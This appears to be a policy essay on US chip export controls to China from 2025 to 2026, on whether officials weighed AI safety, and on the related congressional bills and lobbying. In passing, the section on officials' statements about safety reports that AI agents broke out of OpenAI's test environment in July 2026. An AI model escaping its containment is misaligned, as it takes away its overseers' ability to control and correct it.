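Much of the Trump administration's policy fits the idea that it wanted to keep America's lead in AI but had a different theory of how to do so. Trump refused to sell China even a reduced Blackwell chip. When he approved the H200, he said the policy would keep America's lead in AI. BIS limited sales to half of what American customers had bought. The administration also kept the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and in mid-2025, according to Rhodium Group, BIS was drafting tougher ones. One draft would have withdrawn the exemptions that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix equip their factories in China. Another would have forced Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories.

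David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until 2026, argued for this theory most often. In July 2025, he said it made no sense to give Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a weaker chip. Rhodium Group reports that he also favoured physical audits of exported chips, which suggests he did not simply want to sell as many as possible. In December 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, he said that China was "rejecting" the chip, and a headline that Roy later cited summarised his point as China "outfoxing" American strategy.

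But the administration sold better chips than its own theory required. In December 2025 Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many. He cited testimony to Congress that June by Kessler and Lutnick, who both later defended selling chips to China. If Huawei was that far behind, the United States could have stayed one step ahead without selling the H200.

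Trade and diplomacy help explain the difference. Lutnick linked the H20 sales to rare earths, and Trump announced the H200 sales with a 25 percent payment to the government. On 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its new rule, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, and added that he understood both sides, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A president who put the lead first would have been much less tolerant of a delay in closing a suspected smuggling route.

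So the Trump administration wanted a lead but was willing to trade some of it for other things, which is a version of the rivalry reading. The two administrations disagreed about how to beat China and what they would give up, but neither said in its rules that it wanted to be ahead in order to be careful.

### What officials said about safety

Few of the people who made the 2025 decisions discussed loss of control in public, and those who did were dismissive. Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration abandoned the diffusion rule three months later and allowed H20 sales again two months after that.

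Sacks went further and argued that the safety advocates had been wrong. He objected to the diffusion rule on commercial grounds, because he wanted American technology to spread to friendly countries and the rule restricted that. But in August 2025 he also wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In his account, they had predicted that the leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave the others far behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had stayed close together. That October he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it.

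If no model is about to pull far ahead of the others, there is less need to give its developer time to make it safe. This gave Sacks a plausible argument against the time-buying case in the summer of 2025, when several companies had models of similar ability. The argument was weaker than he made it sound, though. Models that stay close together are evidence that no single company will soon dominate, but several companies with equally good models could each lose control of theirs. When the agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, the company's competitors were close behind it.

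Kessler and Lutnick are harder to classify. In their main statements on the reversals, they talked about innovation, Huawei, changing technology and rare earths. They may have agreed with Sacks, or they may never have connected loss of control with chip exports.

The administration treated the dangers of AI as matters for model releases and diplomacy. In 2026 it held back two companies' models over fears of cyberattacks, and Bessent named runaway AI as a subject for Trump's talks with Xi. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That is the closest anyone behind the November rule came to a safety argument for chip controls, but it concerns the danger from Chinese models and gives American companies no reason to slow down.

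### What can a reversal prove?

Officials can drop a policy because they have rejected the reason for it, because something else outweighs that reason, or because they never held that reason. The decision usually looks the same in all three cases.

Suppose an official thinks a chip control has a safety benefit S and a benefit R in the rivalry with China, and that it costs T in lost sales and diplomatic trouble. The official keeps the control if:

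S + R > T

One official might have an S of 3 and an R of 5, and another an S of 0 and an R of 8. If T is 6, both keep the control. If China then restricts rare earths and T rises to 9, both drop it. Their decisions are the same, so an observer couldn't tell from them which official cared about safety. The July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales is therefore poor evidence that officials gave safety no weight, because the pressure over rare earths was severe enough to sway someone who gave it a fair amount.

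Strict controls are no better evidence that officials cared about safety than loose controls are that they didn't. The April 2025 ban and the November 2026 rule both restricted chips, but the stated reasons for them had nothing to do with losing control of AI. If the April ban was a bargaining chip, as officials later claimed, it was useful because it could be lifted. The November rule followed a scandal that made weak enforcement embarrassing. An official for whom S is zero would have supported either measure if R was large enough.

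The details of the November rule suggest that its drafters wanted to restrict China's access to frontier AI in particular. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, that many chips would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek's training of R1. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it thought they posed less of a threat. A safety advocate might well have drawn similar lines. But BIS reviews applications case by case, using criteria that concern who gets the computing power and what it could do for a foreign military. It did not offer easier access to developers that test their models or agree to limit their pace.

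Measures with small drawbacks are a better test of how much weight safety carried than measures with large ones. Suppose a measure has a safety benefit of 2 for the first official and drawbacks of only 1. That official keeps it, while the one who cares only about rivalry drops it unless it also helps against China. The security standards for model weights come close to being such a measure. BIS could have dropped the limits on how many chips Poland could buy, which caused most of the diplomatic anger, and kept the requirement that approved data centres protect the best models from theft. It had 18 months to write a narrower rule. Instead it removed both, in the same document in which it named "algorithmic theft" as a danger.

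Even that is not conclusive. The weight standards also helped against China, so an official who cared only about rivalry should have wanted to keep them too. BIS may have thought them too burdensome, or given them little attention once it had decided to scrap the whole rule. The H200 conditions are a clearer case. BIS required an independent laboratory to test the chips before they left the United States, but did not require the buyer to test the models it trained on them. Asking Chinese developers to publish such tests would have cost Nvidia little, though some buyers might have refused. An official who cared even modestly about safety had an obvious opportunity to ask for them.

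The evidence is therefore fairly strong that concern about losing control of AI had little influence on chip policy after January 2025. Senior figures openly dismissed the concern, and officials passed up inexpensive ways of acting on it. The evidence is weaker for the Biden years because nobody in that administration dismissed the concern. But its officials gave other reasons for the controls, both in office and afterward, and did nothing to make American companies use the lead over China to develop AI more cautiously. Rivalry with China is enough to explain both administrations' actions, though some Biden officials may have privately seen safety as a further benefit.

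### Congress

While the administration was loosening its controls, large majorities in Congress wanted to tighten them. Five bills attracted the most attention.

| Bill | What it would do | Main stated aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Keep American companies supplied | In the Senate's defence bill in October 2025, left out of the final version that December |
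| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign companies rent through the cloud | Close a loophole | House passed it 369–22, not yet law in November 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell exports to China for two years and let Congress block licences | Keep chips from China's military | House committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, similar proposal pending in the Senate in November |
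| Chip Security Act | Check that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be | Stop smuggling | Pending in the Senate in November 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Stop foreign suppliers filling the gap | Pending in the Senate in November 2026 |

Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports the House vote, and Introl's *The H200 Paradox* reports the committee vote and the terms of the OVERWATCH bill. Introl builds data centres, so it follows the rules closely. The Associated Press described the Senate proposals as still pending on 16 November.

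Supporters of these bills mostly talked about smuggling, loopholes and the Chinese military. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the remote access bill, told the House that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, demanded the government's records on the H200 decision and argued that the sales would add to China's military potential. They pointed out that the Justice Department had called H200 chips "integral to modern military applications", according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. This argument could easily embarrass the administration, because one department had described the chips as military goods while another was preparing to license them.

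Safety groups influenced the contents of some bills more than the reasons politicians gave for them. In 2024 researchers at CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published proposals for verifying where chips are, the central idea of the Chip Security Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns on AI risks, supported that bill and the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic also backed GAIN AI, and Amodei later endorsed OVERWATCH and MATCH. Some supporters also had money at stake. GAIN AI would have given American chip buyers priority, and Microsoft, one of the largest buyers, supported it.

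The administration adopted parts of the bills it had not wanted Congress to pass. The White House opposed GAIN AI, but BIS's H200 rule requires exporters to show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips. The November 2026 rule does much of what the remote access bill would do. But a regulation is easier to reverse than a law, and a future president could withdraw the November rule as quickly as this one withdrew the diffusion rule.

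If the aim is to buy time, a law would have the advantage of lasting, so China could not simply wait for a president who wanted a trade deal. But a ban that only Congress can lift is hard to trade for anything. If Beijing offered a verifiable limit on training in return for Blackwell chips, OVERWATCH would stop the president from accepting until the two years had passed or Congress changed the law. Safety advocates who want the controls as leverage would do better with a law that keeps the ban in place by default and lets the president lift it as part of a safety agreement. The Chip Security Act is more useful to them, since inspectors could also use its location checks to verify an agreement.

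### What advocates gained and lost

On 20 January 2026, a week after BIS announced its H200 policy, Amodei criticized the sales in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "I think this is crazy," he said. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) also quotes him saying the decision had "incredible national security implications".

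Anthropic had made its case in similar terms six days before Trump approved the H200, when Chhabra asked the Senate subcommittee to resist exports of "H200-class chips". He warned that people would come to consider looser chip controls as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible", almost exactly what Sullivan had said in 2022. In his recommendation on chips, he did not suggest that American developers might use the lead to slow down.

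Arguing this way helps because it fits the law and lets politicians of either party vote against arming China without believing that AI might escape human control. The House passed the remote access bill with 94 percent of the votes cast. No bill to make American companies slow down together has come close to that much support. Amodei explained the focus on chips by saying that little else seemed possible at the time, and these votes suggest he had a point.

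The nuclear comparison also leaves out safety advocates' main worry, that an AI system nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are more dangerous in North Korea's hands than in America's because of what North Korea's government might do with them. A senator who accepts the comparison has good reason to stop chip sales to China, but also to want the American version built as fast as possible. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the sales. On the estimates given earlier, selling China the maximum of 850,000 H200s in a year would shorten the American lead by about seven weeks. That is a substantial loss to anyone who hopes to use six months of the lead for safety work, but far less serious than giving a hostile country a finished bomb.

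Amodei has written at length about losing control of AI, so one interview doesn't fairly represent his views. But short quotations reach more people than essays do, and a politician who had never heard of the time-buying argument could plausibly have said this one.

Emphasizing the military objection also has a practical drawback, because the government can answer it without reducing the number of chips it allows to be sold. BIS required H200 buyers to promise that the chips would not serve military or intelligence purposes, which on paper deals with much of Warren and Meeks's complaint. That promise does not address concerns about a close race, because the companies most likely to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian. If advocates had put more weight on the race itself, the obvious remedies would have been a lower limit on sales or some condition on how the buyers develop AI.

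National security arguments did not protect the advocates from political attack either. In January 2026 Sacks wrote "Correct" above a post on X claiming that former Obama and Biden staff were behind OVERWATCH and that Amodei had hired Biden officials to push the issue. Anthropic did employ Chhabra and take advice from Buchanan. The 42–2 committee vote makes a Democratic plot unlikely, but the charge shows how easily opponents could present a safety company's lobbying as partisan or self-interested.

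The biggest problem for safety advocates may be their allies. People who support chip controls because they want to beat China will often oppose giving up some of that lead to slow AI development. Bessent wanted tighter enforcement in November 2026, two months after he had ruled out a pause in AI development because China would not stop. Safety advocates and officials like him can work together for years on smuggling, cloud access and chipmaking machines, and their disagreement will matter only when somebody proposes to slow down. By then the officials will have the lead they wanted, and the advocates will have helped persuade Congress that staying ahead is what matters.

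Chinese officials hear the same arguments. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report on the Nvidia scandal in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts accused American officials of stretching the meaning of national security. Huo Jianguo, who used to run a trade research institute in Beijing, said the United States "has always wanted to tighten controls" and only eases them for a while. An unstated safety motive can't reassure Chinese officials, though they would probably be suspicious whatever Americans said. Amodei now needs some of their trust. Less than eight months after the Davos interview, he was asking the United States to seek coordination with China's government so that both countries could slow down for longer.
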